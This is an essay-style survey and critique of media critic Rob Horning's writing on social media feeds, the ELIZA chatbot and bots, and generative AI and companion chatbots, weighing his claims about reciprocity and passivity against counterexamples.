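# Rob Horning on chatbot companions and AI as a substitute for social relations

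## Horning's critique of social media before ChatGPT

Rob Horning is a critic of media and technology who writes the newsletter *Internal Exile*. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he has written often about chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language and now usually run on a large language model. Some of this writing is about companion chatbots, which people use more as a friend, confidant or partner than as a tool for tasks. He came to the subject through his earlier writing on shopping and social media.

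Early on, Horning wrote a column on consumer culture for PopMatters, an online magazine. Horning was later executive editor of The New Inquiry, a magazine of essays and criticism, and wrote its blog Marginal Utility. The New Inquiry's *Rob Horning* page lists posts on the blog up to December 2017. Horning was also an editor of Real Life, a magazine about living with technology that started in the summer of 2016, and appears on the masthead of its *Special Issues 2016* (2017). In 2019 Horning wrote commentary most weeks for the magazine's newsletter, and has since continued the newsletter independently.

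Horning's account of algorithmic feeds grew out of his account of consumerism, a way of life in which people look for identity and satisfaction mainly in what they individually buy and use. An algorithmic feed is a stream of posts that software picks for each user by predicting what will hold that user's attention.

### An identity without other people

In *The Myth of the Rebel Consumer*, which introduced the PopMatters column, Horning half apologises for the word "consumer". The critic Raymond Williams had complained that it makes people sound as if they destroy whatever they acquire, and preferred to call them users, who put goods to their own purposes. Other theorists, including Michel de Certeau, found a kind of creative resistance in how people use what they buy. Horning mocks this idea with the example of a shopper who picks up a Herb Alpert record in a thrift store to express dismay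 at the music industry.

Horning doubts that anyone in the industry would feel threatened. A company will readily agree with a customer who complains about a stale bag of potato chips, but it has no use for that customer's opinion on whether schools should serve chips to children, and even less for customers who organise their neighbours against a new big-box store. Choosing among products does not change who decides what gets produced and how.

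Horning defines consumerism as a set of behaviours that fixes people in the existing order while giving them an identity that feels natural and self-made. Goods make this possible by letting a person build an identity "without the hassles of dealing with actual other people". Horning pictures each consumer as creative, sensitive and alone in a private playpen, and describes consumerism as the force that keeps the playpens apart.

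Horning asserts this more than he argues for it, and one of his examples counts against it. Fraternity boys who wear rugged work boots to show that they will never need them are dressing for an audience, because the joke fails without one.

Horning seems to have included the audience later. In an essay for the Dutch art magazine Metropolis M, Horning separates consumption, the using up of a physical thing, from consumerism, the play of meanings around it. On-demand apps offer the thing without any worry about how others will interpret the choice. Sites such as Pinterest offer the meanings without the thing, and on them the phone stops being an "isolation machine" and becomes a portal to endless connection and assessment. Other people appear here mostly as judges of a display, and they make few claims of their own on the person displaying.

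### A cure that deepens the illness

"Sick of Myself", an essay Horning published in Real Life, is about what such an audience does to a person. The essay begins with a time when people's identities were more or less set by family, place and religion. As identity became something for individuals to achieve, it also became something they could fail at. Horning thinks social media prospered by offering to help people achieve it.

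The essay borrows the concept of ontological security from the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, whose book *The Divided Self* (1960) tried to make psychosis understandable from the sufferer's point of view. Ontologically secure people take it for granted that they are real, alive, whole and the same person from one day to the next. Markham's *Losing your sense of self* similarly describes this security as a stability that meets the need to experience oneself as continuous in time. Ontologically insecure people cannot assume any of this. Events that would not trouble others make them doubt their own existence, and they put a great deal of effort into holding the self together.

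Horning argues that a social media profile seems to remedy insecurity because it stays in one place and records a life while its owner changes jobs and roles. But the platform ranks the owner's posts by likes and shares, which turns identity into a contest. It also archives them, so a self the owner dropped long ago can resurface, or a garbled version can circulate as the real one. The owner can correct the picture only by adding to it, and every addition is one more thing to rank and store. Horning compares the resulting self to a vacuum that stays empty however much is poured in. Laing had also used the image of a vacuum, to describe the patient who dreads that reality will rush in and obliterate them. Horning's version is less terrifying and more tedious, and it suits a company whose business is collecting data.

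Horning's earlier piece *Social Media Is Not Self-Expression* (The New Inquiry, November 2014) explains the mechanism in more detail. He discusses the writer Michael Barthel, who had contrasted PJ Harvey making demos alone in a seaside restaurant with his own need for constant encouragement on Tumblr. Horning argues that the encouragement cannot reassure him. It focuses a person's general worry about belonging on how the latest post will be judged, and the visible count gives them a number to beat next time. Horning admits that the contrast between inner-directed and attention-seeking work is "very dubious", given how much good art people have made to get noticed.

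Horning applies a clinical concept to hundreds of millions of ordinary users, but offers no measure of how insecure they were before or after they joined. An archive could also make people feel more secure, since someone who scrolls back through ten years of photographs may find it easier to see their past and present as one story. His argument is strongest on incentives, because a platform that earns money from repeated posting has little reason to leave its users feeling complete.

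### Addressing one user at a time

By 2019 Horning had turned from what users post to what they see. *Understanding Makes the Mind Lazy*, a Real Life newsletter piece of 25 January 2019, responded to a rumour, denied by Instagram, that the platform showed any account's posts to only 7% of its followers. Horning asked why rumours of this kind kept coming back, and attributed them to the companies' need to persuade advertisers that targeting works while persuading everyone else that it does not work too well. Procter & Gamble had cut $200 million of digital advertising, partly because the metrics looked unreliable, yet it still hoped for what it called "one-to-one brand building", the kind of hope that secrecy about the software sustains.

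Nobody can see anybody else's feed, and Horning argues that this isolation is part of what Facebook sells. Each user can feel like the implied subject of everything on the screen, "important, singled out, worthy of decoding". Users can then wonder why the software chose a post and what the choice implies about their taste, which makes the post interesting beyond its content.

To enjoy this personal attention, users need a kind of double-think that Horning calls disavowal. They must believe that the software is accurate enough to cater to them but too weak to control them. Yet they also believe it has indoctrinated other people, so the pleasure of the attention comes with suspicion of their peers.

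The attention is also hardly personal. Facebook needs to know what share of a large group will respond to an advertisement for meal kits, not which members will. Users who feel singled out are part of a statistical group whose other members they cannot see.

The piece's only figures come from a Pew survey. About half of Facebook users said they were uncomfortable when they saw how the site categorised them, and 27% said the categories did not represent them accurately. This supports Horning's claim that targeting unsettles people, but it does not show that the categories change how people see themselves, which is his larger claim.

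Horning also sees limits to what the companies can do. He argues that no amount of data can make people remember only what a company can exploit, or stop them from doing something new. When a Washington Post critic accused Facebook of destroying authentic memory, Horning answered that calling some memories inauthentic is an aesthetic judgment on how other people live. He does worry about convenience, which works as a form of social control because a company can easily predict that people will do whatever is easiest.

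### Learning to like passivity

Two later pieces in Real Life's *Weekly Newsletter* extend the point about convenience. "Vanity metrics" (6 September 2019) responded to news that Instagram, Twitter and Facebook were experimenting with hiding public like counts, supposedly for users' well-being. Horning dismissed that motive and argued that, with or without the counts, the feed mixes paid material with enough tolerable material to keep users from searching for anything else. Over time, he argued, users grow indifferent to wanting particular things and start to enjoy the indifference.

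"The New Math" (15 November 2019) opens by noting that the philosopher Theodor Adorno argued in the 1940s against something very like a "like" button. Horning goes further here, arguing that the self-expression platforms promise is mainly an alibi and that their central pleasure is being shown what one is supposed to see. In his account, individual users matter little to the system, which takes apart the data they supply and recombines it.

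Horning made the case most fully in *The overload*, a New Inquiry piece from April 2016 that predates both. It objected to a magazine article that treated information overload as a fact of nature and algorithmic sorting as the unavoidable fix. Horning pointed out that making a Twitter list or a Facebook group is only hard when everyone insists that nobody can do it, and that the platforms press people to follow more and more accounts. Horning concluded that the companies stage the overload so that users learn helplessness and come to enjoy surrender, much as people enjoy being overpowered by the sublime. Users in that state should also be easier to advertise to.

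Horning doesn't have enough evidence for his claim about purpose. He infers what the companies intend from what profits them, and cites no engineer or internal document. A company could arrive at the same feed without meaning to teach anyone helplessness, by keeping whatever made people spend more time on the site. Horning conceded something close to this in a March 2019 newsletter piece, "To Deny Oneself Is a Luxury", which calls it a "trap" to assume that tech companies want to dictate behaviour. The concession doesn't undermine his argument about passivity, which depends much more on what feeds do to people than on what anyone intended.

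Horning's clearest case was TikTok, which he wrote about in *I Write the Songs*, a 2020 essay in Real Life. Suppose a woman opens the app on the bus home, wanting nothing in particular. She watches all of a video of a man restoring a rusty pan, skips a dance after a second, and plays a clip of a half-familiar song twice. The company learns something from each response, even though she hasn't typed or liked anything, and because the videos are so short, it learns a lot per minute. The technology analyst Eugene Wei called this "passive personalization" and admired how effortless it was. Horning replies that the woman is also learning to be someone this feed can satisfy.

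After twenty minutes the feed is full of old tools and songs from the right decade, and she feels that it knows her. On Horning's account, her passivity now feels like self-assertion. The sequence of videos is about her, whatever the subject of each one. She also has the satisfaction of getting what she wanted without first going without it or working out what it was, which Horning calls "continually winning at wanting".

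When a listener finds a song through her feed, the feed takes the place of people who could have told her about it. Horning borrows a list of such people from Eric Drott, who writes about music streaming. It includes the record shop clerk, the enthusiasts in a local scene, and the older sibling with better records. They would have had tastes of their own, and might have laughed at hers or expected her to listen to something in return. The feed seems to be her servant, and using it involves no such exchange. She also can't easily talk about what she saw with the passenger beside her, who has been watching something else. Horning finds an earlier account of this arrangement in the critic Günther Anders, who wrote in 1956 that conditioning works best when it reaches each person separately, at home, disguised as fun.

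When other commentators warned that TikTok could train American children to love the Chinese Communist Party, the way you train a dog with food, Horning called the idea paranoid.

### What about friends?

The woman on the bus might also send the song to her sister. People organise parties on Facebook and keep up with cousins abroad, and a theory that describes users as isolated has to account for these uses.

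Horning's 2014 essay in The New Inquiry discusses Paul Miller, a journalist who spent a year without the internet in the hope of a more meaningful life and ended up with his old discontent and more loneliness. Horning concludes that online contact contains "real sociality" and that nobody can opt out of a society it has already reshaped. Horning objects to the form this contact takes. In a friendship, each side gives attention and effort, and each can make claims on the other. Horning argues that social media sell people control over this reciprocity. They provide a sort of dashboard that makes social life look like a personal consumption experience, which users can check and adjust at will. The control is an illusion, as users discover whenever they post something and wait for a reply.

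The New Inquiry piece on overload adds a commercial reason why friendship gets diluted. Facebook needs friends because they are the "social glue" that makes people feel they must check the site. But ads fit awkwardly on a page where friends only talk to friends, so the company blends in the professional content people are used to seeing beside ads. The ideal user ends up watching the feed like television. Posting matters less because Facebook can also gather data from browsing and likes.

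These replies only partly answer the objection. They explain why a company would want to surround friendship with other things, and why managing friends from a screen might make people anxious. They do not show that anyone's friendships got worse, and Horning does not compare groups of users. Real Life itself discussed some contrary evidence in October 2016, a paper titled "Online Social Integration Is Associated With Reduced Mortality Risk". The association may only mean that healthy, sociable people are also sociable online. It still fits poorly with any claim that online contact is worthless, but Horning never made that claim.

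Horning did not recommend leaving social media, either. In the 2014 essay, he blames capitalism, not the internet, and closes by hoping that people might use the same services without setting individuality against social life. The friendship objection applies less to TikTok than it did to Facebook in 2014, though, because TikTok can fill a user's feed before they have added any friends. Users can still send clips to people they know, but the feed would work just as well if they had nobody to send them to.

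## An early defence of taking bots seriously

Two years before the TikTok essay, Horning argued in *Bot Feelings*, his short introduction to an issue of Real Life, that people do not degrade themselves by taking a bot seriously. Readers who knew his criticism of algorithmic feeds might have expected him to argue the opposite. The introduction dates from the week of 7 May 2018, going by the date that UNC Charlotte's list of Damien Patrick Williams's publications gives for one of the issue's two essays.

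### A double made of old tweets

Horning begins with a "Rob Horning Bot" that had appeared on Twitter a few years earlier, when he posted there more often. It had a copy of his picture and posted text that software had assembled from thousands of his tweets. Bots of this kind were easy to make. Muffinlabs' *Your Very Own ebooks Twitter Account* (2013) offered a script that could imitate any account with a Markov chain, a method that picks each word according to which words followed the previous one or two in the source text, without representing what a sentence means. The script posted every few hours and replied to anyone who mentioned the bot.

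Horning does not say how his own imitator worked. He found its tweets mostly nonsense, though a few were things he wished he had thought of. He was flattered but wondered whether someone was mocking him. If a few lines of code could produce his pronouncements, he thought, his insights might be no better than a random shuffle of his favourite words.

Targeted ads and recommendations gave Horning a similar feeling. He pictures them as a double, like the one in Dostoyevsky's story, who goes around wanting and enjoying things on his behalf. He thinks he is more likely to be drawn to this "second self" than replaced by it, and to try to become as efficient and predictable as his data. People with the insecure sense of self he had described in social media users might well welcome such a steady model.

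The bot is weak evidence that he was predictable. It copied his vocabulary but produced mostly word salad, and a reader who knows the words are his will remember the few lines that sound like him. But his fear of wanting to resemble the bot doesn't depend on its accuracy, because people can model themselves on a bad likeness.

### A companion without demands

Horning thinks a general unease about bots comes from the same fear, that people may come to prefer machines that cater to them over people who challenge them or expect them to take responsibility, and may grow more machine-like to keep these interactions smooth. He finds this idea in *The Second Self* (1984) by Sherry Turkle, a psychologist who studies how people relate to computers. Turkle described the computer as "a companion without emotional demands", which a loner could use without ever feeling alone or vulnerable to another person.

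Turkle told the interviewer Terrence McNally that the book's title came from a 13-year-old girl who programmed a small personal computer. The girl said that programming meant putting a little piece of your mind into the computer's mind, and that you came to see it differently. She had done this on purpose and learned from it, whereas strangers made Horning's double from what he had left online.

In Nolan and Turkle's *A Conversation with Sherry Turkle* (2012), Turkle recalled that her 1984 book expressed reservations about people getting stuck in simulated worlds without friction, meaning the effort, disagreement and risk of rejection that come with other people. Horning uses a stronger word, writing that Turkle and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw users' attachment to an early chatbot as a kind of "debasement".

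Weizenbaum wrote that chatbot, ELIZA, at MIT in the 1960s. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum set out to build a research platform, not a chatbot. He wanted to study conversation between people and machines, including how each side interprets and misinterprets the other's words. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, identifies the program's most famous persona as DOCTOR, which imitated a therapist who draws patients out by echoing them.

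For the history, Horning refers readers to *Faking It*, Jacqueline Feldman's essay in the same issue of Real Life. If a user typed that her mother hated her, ELIZA might print a question about who else hated her. When it had no suitable template, it could print "Please go on." About 200 lines of code were enough because users supplied much of the meaning themselves. Weizenbaum had noticed that when a patient mentions a boat ride and a psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he or she knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about its replies, although the program had no purposes.

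Weizenbaum's secretary asked for time alone with ELIZA. When he said he planned to record people's sessions, users accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. By 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum had turned against ELIZA and was calling its admirers deluded. According to a Guardian profile quoted in MetaFilter's *A Index of the Insanity of Our World*, he also feared more broadly that computers were leading people to think of themselves as little more than machines. Horning's worry about his double is a version of this fear.

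Feldman also cites the scholar Elizabeth A. Wilson, who thought the secretary and other users were enjoying a kind of imaginative play. Horning had once defended robot lovers in much the same way. In *Dating robots*, published in The New Inquiry on 9 December 2012, he compared Turkle's worries to an old fear that novels would corrupt women readers, who supposedly could not tell when to stop believing in them. He admitted to a similar prejudice, since he tended to credit himself with subtle ways of enjoying fiction and to assume that everyone else took it literally.

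Horning's earlier defence treated robots as a medium, something like a novel in three dimensions, and did not require them to have minds. He was responding to David Levy's book *Love and Sex With Robots* (2007), which he read as implying that a robot loves a man if the man thinks it does. Horning objected that being moved by Anna Karenina does not make her real. He thought a person with a robot would be just as alone as a person with a book, and he saw no harm in that.

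### Does scripted talk count?

In 2018 Horning argued that anyone who finds attachment to ELIZA debasing must believe there is something ennobling about the way people usually treat each other. He doubted that there is. People get through many encounters with small talk, platitudes and habitual gestures, often so that one can buy something from the other smoothly. He considered these exchanges as scripted and instrumental as any with a bot.

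This is convincing for some encounters. A traveller who buys a ticket from a machine has lost little if the clerk never looked up anyway. But a scripted conversation can still matter to the people in it. In *Bots* (2016), an earlier Real Life collection by Horning, Avner and colleagues, the political economist William Davies considers the question "How are you?" Someone who answered "7 out of 10" would give more information than someone who said "Fine, thanks", but would have misunderstood the question. Davies takes from Wittgenstein the idea that such questions are mainly a way for people to relate to each other, and hardly anyone asks them to find out a fact.

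Suppose a man collects a prescription every month and exchanges the same few words with the pharmacist. One month she says "Fine" in a flat voice, and he asks whether something is wrong. He can ask because their routine has kept them on speaking terms. A current chatbot can also depart from a routine and ask a good question, so flexibility alone does not distinguish the pharmacist from a chatbot. But the pharmacist may be glad he asked or wish he had not, and next month she may ask how he is. If a program prints the same words and has no experience of its own, there is nobody to receive his concern.

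Horning had made a related point at the end of *Dating robots*. He described dating as full of scripts, from the pickup artist's routine to the standard first date, and said people find them comforting because they limit risk. He thought love was more likely when people let go of the script and discovered that the other person "is not like a robot at all". If he is right, a first date can be as formulaic as a session with ELIZA and still lead to that discovery, which the session cannot.

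The argument from small talk also compares the wrong things, because Turkle was worried about companionship, not impersonal exchanges in shops. At most, Horning has shown that critics should not judge machines against an idealised picture of human company, which does not establish that machines are no worse than actual human company. He describes the relations Turkle feared as "unreciprocal nonrelationships", but his reply never addresses the lack of reciprocity, which became central to his writing after ChatGPT.

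If people already treat each other mechanically, machines might make the habit worse, as Janna Avner suggests in an essay in *Bots* about robots designed as meek, friendly women. Avner asks why anyone would work on their ability to care once machines existed to soothe them. Avner offers no data for this guess about how people will behave, and Horning offers none for his more hopeful guess that attention to bots could improve how people treat one another.

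### Who counts as a mind?

Horning's other premise is that, throughout history, some people have refused to treat others as persons and have used that refusal to justify oppression, exploitation and extermination. People therefore do not automatically have a respect for humanity that they might lose by talking to machines. He also takes from Williams's Real Life essay, *What It's Like to Be a Bot*, the claim that humans are not a universal template for thought or consciousness, since minds come in different bodies and differ accordingly.

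He concludes that "it doesn't think like us" is a bad reason to say that something doesn't think. People have used the same reasoning against each other, and using it on bots protects that habit. He argues that ethics should not depend on "the failures of our imagination". So he sees nothing debasing in talking to a bot, supposing that it might have a different kind of mind, and paying attention to the differences. Doing so could even be practice for treating people better.

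The rule about dissimilarity is sound even if no machine ever has a mind, but it only removes one reason for excluding bots, without giving a reason to include them. The historical comparison can obscure this. The people whom others refused to recognise had human bodies and lives and could protest, so their persecutors had to ignore a great deal of evidence. With ELIZA, the evidence points the other way. *Faking It* recounts that Weizenbaum wrote in his 1966 paper that a program's magic "crumbles away" once someone explains its workings plainly, and that he set out to explain ELIZA in this way. ELIZA's rules for rearranging sentences account for everything it did, and they are so simple that there is little left for a mind to explain. Describing a mechanism does not always rule out a mind, however, since brains have mechanisms too.

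Horning had touched on this difficulty in his introductory note to *Bots*. He wrote that nobody can enter anyone else's consciousness, so he would not be entirely surprised if other people doubted his. People can adjust a bot's code and measure its obedience, but they would still have to take its word that it thinks. This makes the two cases sound more alike than they are, because a person who doubts a neighbour's consciousness can at least reason that the neighbour has the same kind of brain and a similar upbringing.

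A bot's claims about its experiences are also poor evidence when it has learned to talk from people. The bot that imitated Horning might have tweeted that it had drunk too much coffee, simply because he had. Williams warns that people can make bots lie about their experiences to exploit human sympathy. Horning leaves this warning out of his introduction.

In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes three biases that lead people to assume intelligence and consciousness go together. Anthropocentrism treats the human example as the definition, human exceptionalism puts humans at the top of every hierarchy, and anthropomorphism projects human qualities onto things that resemble people only superficially. Horning's argument is a good corrective to the first two but offers little protection against anthropomorphism, the mistake Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users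 were making.

Seth doubts that computation can produce consciousness, a position summed up in the title of Gardels (2026), *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Williams, by contrast, thought people should be prepared to find consciousness in nonbiological materials. The question is still open, and Horning's claim is compatible with either answer because he defends only positing the *possibility* of another kind of mind.

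But Horning's careful wording limits his defence to people who talk to a bot and try to work out how it differs from a person. Weizenbaum's secretary seems, from the story, to have wanted privacy to talk about herself. She was treating ELIZA as a confidant, and if she believed that it understood her, she was projecting her own way of thinking onto it, which is the habit Horning wants people to give up. If she had studied the differences closely, she would have learned that the program didn't understand what she typed. So one can accept everything Horning says about unfamiliar minds and still agree with Weizenbaum about his users.

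### Thinking unselfishly

Horning ends by proposing that becoming more like a machine might not make people less humane. He writes that networked computers give their users a sense of intersubjectivity, the shared understanding that arises when people recognise one another as having minds. Someone online is always thinking with a group. They may feel less in charge of their own thoughts, but he suggests that this feeling can also reassure them that they belong.

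Horning draws on *Verbal Tics*, an earlier Real Life essay by Feldman about writing lines for a bot whose "brain" consisted of roughly 100,000 human sentences. Feldman compares the bot's borrowed speech with the habits people pick up from friends, and remembers copying a college classmate's laugh for a few months. Horning takes the idea much further and imagines each person as a small machine running one subroutine of a larger consciousness. Thinking like a machine would then mean "thinking unselfishly rather than thinking without feeling". He had been gloomier in his 2016 note, where he predicted that people would insist on bots as self-centred as themselves because they could not control any other kind.

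At the start of the essay, "like a machine" means becoming a more predictable version of oneself, and the double that tempts Horning contains only his own past. By the end, it means depending on other people. Feldman's borrowed laugh is a good example of such dependence, but he borrowed it from a friend, and a network does not create friendships merely by connecting people. Eight months later, in his newsletter piece on Instagram, Horning stressed how feeds isolate their users.

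## Generative AI and the loss of reciprocity, 2023 to mid-2024

When ChatGPT appeared, Horning was more struck by the money behind it than by the new era many people thought it had started. In "Doom loopism", a newsletter post quoted in *An accelerationist response to generative AI* (2023), he wrote that the term "AI" refers less to a technology than to scale. He thought generative models came about more because a few enormously rich companies finally had enough data and computing power to run them than because anyone had invented a new way to replace human beings. Dodik and Weigel make a related argument about the data in *The American Fever Dream*. They argue that models could be trained on people's social lives only after the digital economy had turned those lives into something to buy and sell. They think these models automate "social doing", a wider set of human capacities than intelligence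 or intellectual work.

### Spam before ChatGPT

Others worried about the volume of text. The literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum warned in The Atlantic in 2023 of a "textpocalypse", which Electronic Book Review's *Thoughts on the Textpocalypse* summarises as the prospect of ever-growing streams of machine-generated content. Horning (2024), in *Reciprocal human investment*, an essay for the Australian magazine Overland, answered that inboxes, search engines and online shops were already full of unwanted messages that companies had designed to manipulate people. He argued that the filters on these services had long worked for advertisers, so the places easiest to fill with AI text were ones that users had already lost. He joked that old-fashioned advertising might come to seem charmingly handmade next to AI text.

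Horning thinks that talk of a coming flood lets people treat automated communication as a future threat when it is already an ordinary part of their lives. He is right about the history, but he overlooks a language model's ability to tailor a message to one person. Most people can spot traditional spam at a glance because the sender wrote it for many strangers. Someone who receives a generated message about their own work may have to read several paragraphs before deciding whether anyone meant what it says.

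### Communication as a chore

The essay's main example comes from the writer Lincoln Michel, who had watched Google demonstrate software that summarised unread emails and then generated replies. Michel imagined inboxes full of emails that no human had read or written, and then unread AI reviews of AI novels that nobody buys.

Horning admits he was indifferent at first. He thought nobody would force him to take part, and the machines' pointless activity might even make him feel more at home in the real world. He also points out that people had predicted the same thing about autocomplete, picturing two assistants aimed at each other like mirrors.

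Horning is more interested in the prediction's assumption that all of culture is what the anthropologist David Graeber called a bullshit job, work that seems pointless even to the person doing it. On this view, communication is a chore that anyone or anything could do alone, and the only way to improve it is to get through it faster. Horning contrasts this with a reciprocal exchange, in which people work out a common purpose or find common interests.

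Google had presented a cheerful version of the same idea in 2018, when it announced that Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence, was saving people from typing more than a billion characters a week, enough to fill 1,000 copies of *The Lord of the Rings*. Horning found the comparison bizarre. It implies that imaginative writing is just typing, and that people can put the effort they save on one document straight into a more rewarding one. Google's figure also doesn't show what people did with the time they saved.

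Horning argues that automation makes tasks more rote and draining, and that people then have to do more of them. He doesn't explain why there would be more, but a likely reason is that when a reply takes five seconds, people send more messages and expect more replies. His evidence is the journalist Josh Dzieza's report on pieceworkers who click yes or no on endless fragments of text to train AI models. Their work sounds miserable, but AI companies created it rather than automating something the workers already did, so the example doesn't show that a Gmail user's correspondence gets emptier. Horning's general rule, that automation doesn't free people for meaningful tasks, is also too strong, since washing machines freed up the time people had spent washing sheets by hand.

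### What each person puts in

Suppose Ruth wants a former colleague, Tom, to comment on her grant application. She types "ask Tom to read my application, friendly", and her software writes four paragraphs, with good wishes for his children and a mention of how much his advice once helped her. Tom's software cuts this to one line, "Ruth wants comments by Friday", and offers him three replies. He taps one. His software expands it into a warm paragraph, and Ruth's software reports that Tom has agreed.

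Ruth has written seven words and Tom has tapped once. Her request and his answer have both arrived, but Ruth can't tell whether Tom was pleased to hear from her or thought about his week before agreeing. Even if Tom read all four paragraphs, he couldn't tell whether she had remembered his children.

Horning's central claim is that "realness" depends on "reciprocal human investment". This reciprocity supports intersubjectivity, people's understanding of one another as fellow minds. In 2018 he hoped that networked computers might give people a sense of intersubjectivity. He now reads Michel's vision as one in which automated content fills every available space before such understanding can develop. He had defended bots in *Bot Feelings* by pointing out that people follow scripts too, but Ruth and Tom no longer have to perform their scripts.

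Their exchange still has some reciprocity, though, because Tom has made a promise and Ruth can hold him to it. If he spends an hour on her application on Thursday night, he will have given her far more than a well-written email. The argument works better for a letter of condolence, where the writer's attention is most of what the recipient gets from it.

The more serious damage may be to people who do make the effort. If Ruth had written all four paragraphs herself, Tom would have received much the same email and might have let his software shorten it anyway. Horning says that generated content makes human investment harder to perceive, but he does not say that it makes such investment impossible.

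Horning thinks the longing to return to the way people talked before is also an illusion, which generated content creates after the fact. People start to imagine that they have lost a purer form of communication, and that one person could recover it by being earnest enough. Ruth might send Tom a long, confessional letter to prove that she is not a machine. But software can write confessions, and her sincerity alone cannot supply Tom's half of the exchange, so nothing she does by herself will ever seem real enough.

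Given this warning, Horning only has to claim that people could sometimes tell when someone had made an effort for them, not that they once communicated well.

A few months later, Horning (2024) described a similar loss in search. His newsletter post of 19 June, *Dialectic of simulation*, responded to a report by Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media that Google image searches were returning many generated pictures. A search engine could treat every query as a prompt, generate new images, and reuse the ones people clicked. Someone who searched for a 1950s kitchen would get an ideal kitchen instead of a real one that somebody had cooked in and that a person had some reason to photograph, even in bad light.

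### Harangued by machines

The problem Horning foresees is that people will lack the means to stop chatbots from "continually haranguing us from all corners and all channels". He does not expect people to depend on chatbots too much or to find them emotionally satisfying. He expects people to spend more and more of their time dealing with chatbots, although neither the machines nor the companies they represent can reciprocate.

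This conclusion is odd, since Horning began by saying that nobody would make him engage with any of it. He never explains what changed his mind. His first reaction seems right for AI novels, which he can leave unread, but wrong for messages that people have to read for work.

*Adversarial Communication* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. A programmer has a bot write some code, and a colleague has to review it, which takes time from the colleague's own work and earns no reward. If the feature succeeds, the programmer may get a promotion, and if it causes trouble, people will think the colleague reviewed it carelessly. Ruth and Tom both save effort, but here only the programmer does, and the colleague has more work. The programmer Ray Myers complains of the same imbalance in remarks collected in *Quoting Ray Myers*. Myers says text pasted from a chatbot usually isn't garbage, but it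 is so wordy that the reader has to sift through it and guess what the sender wanted.

Horning thinks the constant noise will eventually wear away people's ability to talk to one another. He expects them to lose the ability to write, and later the desire to, because using language will seem like a hassle and they will hardly expect good faith when they begin. When generated language removes the need for any "effort of attunement", the work of adjusting to another person, people stop practising it. He thinks they may also lose the ability to carry on an inner dialogue.

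He doesn't say how that last loss would happen, but Ruth's email suggests one way. If she had explained why she wanted Tom's comments, she might have noticed that she mostly wanted him to tell her the application was good. But skipping one explanation doesn't mean she has lost a skill. Horning cites no study of people's writing or conversation before and after they adopted these tools, and he says only that the skills will "presumably" erode.

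### Writing in a second language

Drafting software can also help people communicate. A woman who has recently moved to Norway wants to tell her son's teacher that the boy has slept badly since his grandfather died. She writes the message in Spanish, has a chatbot translate it into Norwegian, and changes one phrase that she can tell sounds too official. The teacher now knows to keep an eye on the boy.

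Horning's essay doesn't discuss a case like this, but his principle allows for it. He objected to Google because it confused writing with typing, so he can hardly measure a writer's investment by how much she types. The mother supplied the facts and the concern, and she checked how the message would sound to its reader. Myers thinks that when a reader makes an effort to understand, the writer should make "some corresponding effort" to be understood. The mother made that effort, while Ruth mostly did not.

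Some of Horning's broader statements leave out users like the novelist in The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*. He remarks that AI will be very helpful to people who don't care about speaking in good faith, and he gives no example of anyone using it in good faith. The novelist describes the fear that language models will strip prose of its voice, but reports finding that they could do the opposite. Her early results included a story in which a psychopathic Ringo led the Beatles into extortion. Her experiments with fiction reveal little about how most people answer email, but they do suggest that a user who steers a model closely can put something personal into what it writes.

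The mother may also lose some practice in Norwegian. But she can compare her phrasing with the chatbot's, and without its help she might have sent nothing.

Horning's point about perception applies to her more strongly than his point about skill. A teacher who gets dozens of generated emails a week may skim hers. *On Substack and AI* asserts that software for detecting AI text is especially likely to flag students who write in English as a second language. If so, some of the people with the most to gain from these tools are also the most likely to be suspected of not meaning what they write.

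### TikTok, GPT-4o and the tired self

In May 2024, Horning wrote about GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had just announced that could hold a spoken conversation in an expressive voice, and that people might be glad to hear from. His post, "Empires of Modern Passivity", approached the model through TikTok and the French Marxist Guy Debord. The syllabus for *COMM 7018*, a course on social media theory, dates the post to 17 May.

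In *The Society of the Spectacle* (1967), Debord used "spectacle" to mean a condition of life in which people experience the world and each other mainly through images and goods that others produce, and become spectators of a life they have little part in making. The Hedgehog Review (2023) had already applied the idea to TikTok, comparing the app to a reality television producer because it lets people share anything they do as entertainment.

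Horning concentrates on the viewer. In a passage reproduced in *TikTok as spectacle*, he argues that TikTok confuses having an experience with watching someone else have one. Debord had written that people who must passively accept an alien everyday life resort to "magical devices" that give them the illusion of reacting to it. Horning suggests that TikTok is such a device because it makes passivity feel like agency, a point he had argued in 2020.

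The course notes *W1* explain another concept in the post, interpassivity, which they trace to a 2017 book by Robert Pfaller. It means getting pleasure from having someone or something else experience a thing in one's place. A video recorder "watches" programmes for its owner, and a person in a recipe video cooks for the viewer. Tom's software similarly relieves him of reading, though he probably gets less pleasure from it.

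Horning argues that a chatbot converses to keep people talking, just as TikTok's feed exists to keep them watching, even though chatbot users seem less passive because they have to type or speak. He asks sarcastically who wouldn't want to chat with "a talking advertisement". But he then describes a real attraction, comparing the chatbot to a feed that can "put into words how everything is centered on you", which TikTok's users had to infer from a run of videos.

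*W1* raises a fair objection to the talk of passivity. Since the 1980s, scholars in media and cultural studies have paid more attention to what audiences do with what they watch, and now consider the older picture of blank, manipulated viewers discredited. For example, someone who watches a recipe video may then cook the dish. The comparison with TikTok was also partly a forecast in May 2024, when ChatGPT had no advertising and long conversations cost OpenAI money.

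The post also fits poorly with the Overland essay. In February, Horning described chatbots that pestered people who could not get rid of them, and he dismissed emotional satisfaction as the main worry. Three months later he described a chatbot that holds people by making them feel important. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a business may use one program to chase unpaid bills and another to keep subscribers company. But they call for different remedies, because a spam filter does not help against a chatbot that people want to hear from.

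Another of Horning's posts from that spring helps explain why they might want to hear it. *Parasocial consumption* (steveo, 2024), a blog entry of 22 May, quotes Horning on *The Weariness of the Self*, a 1998 book by the French sociologist Alain Ehrenberg. Ehrenberg calls neurosis "the tragedy of guilt" and depression "the tragedy of inadequacy". Roughly, people who live under strict rules suffer because they want what the rules forbid, while people who are free to become whoever they like suffer because they feel unequal to the task.

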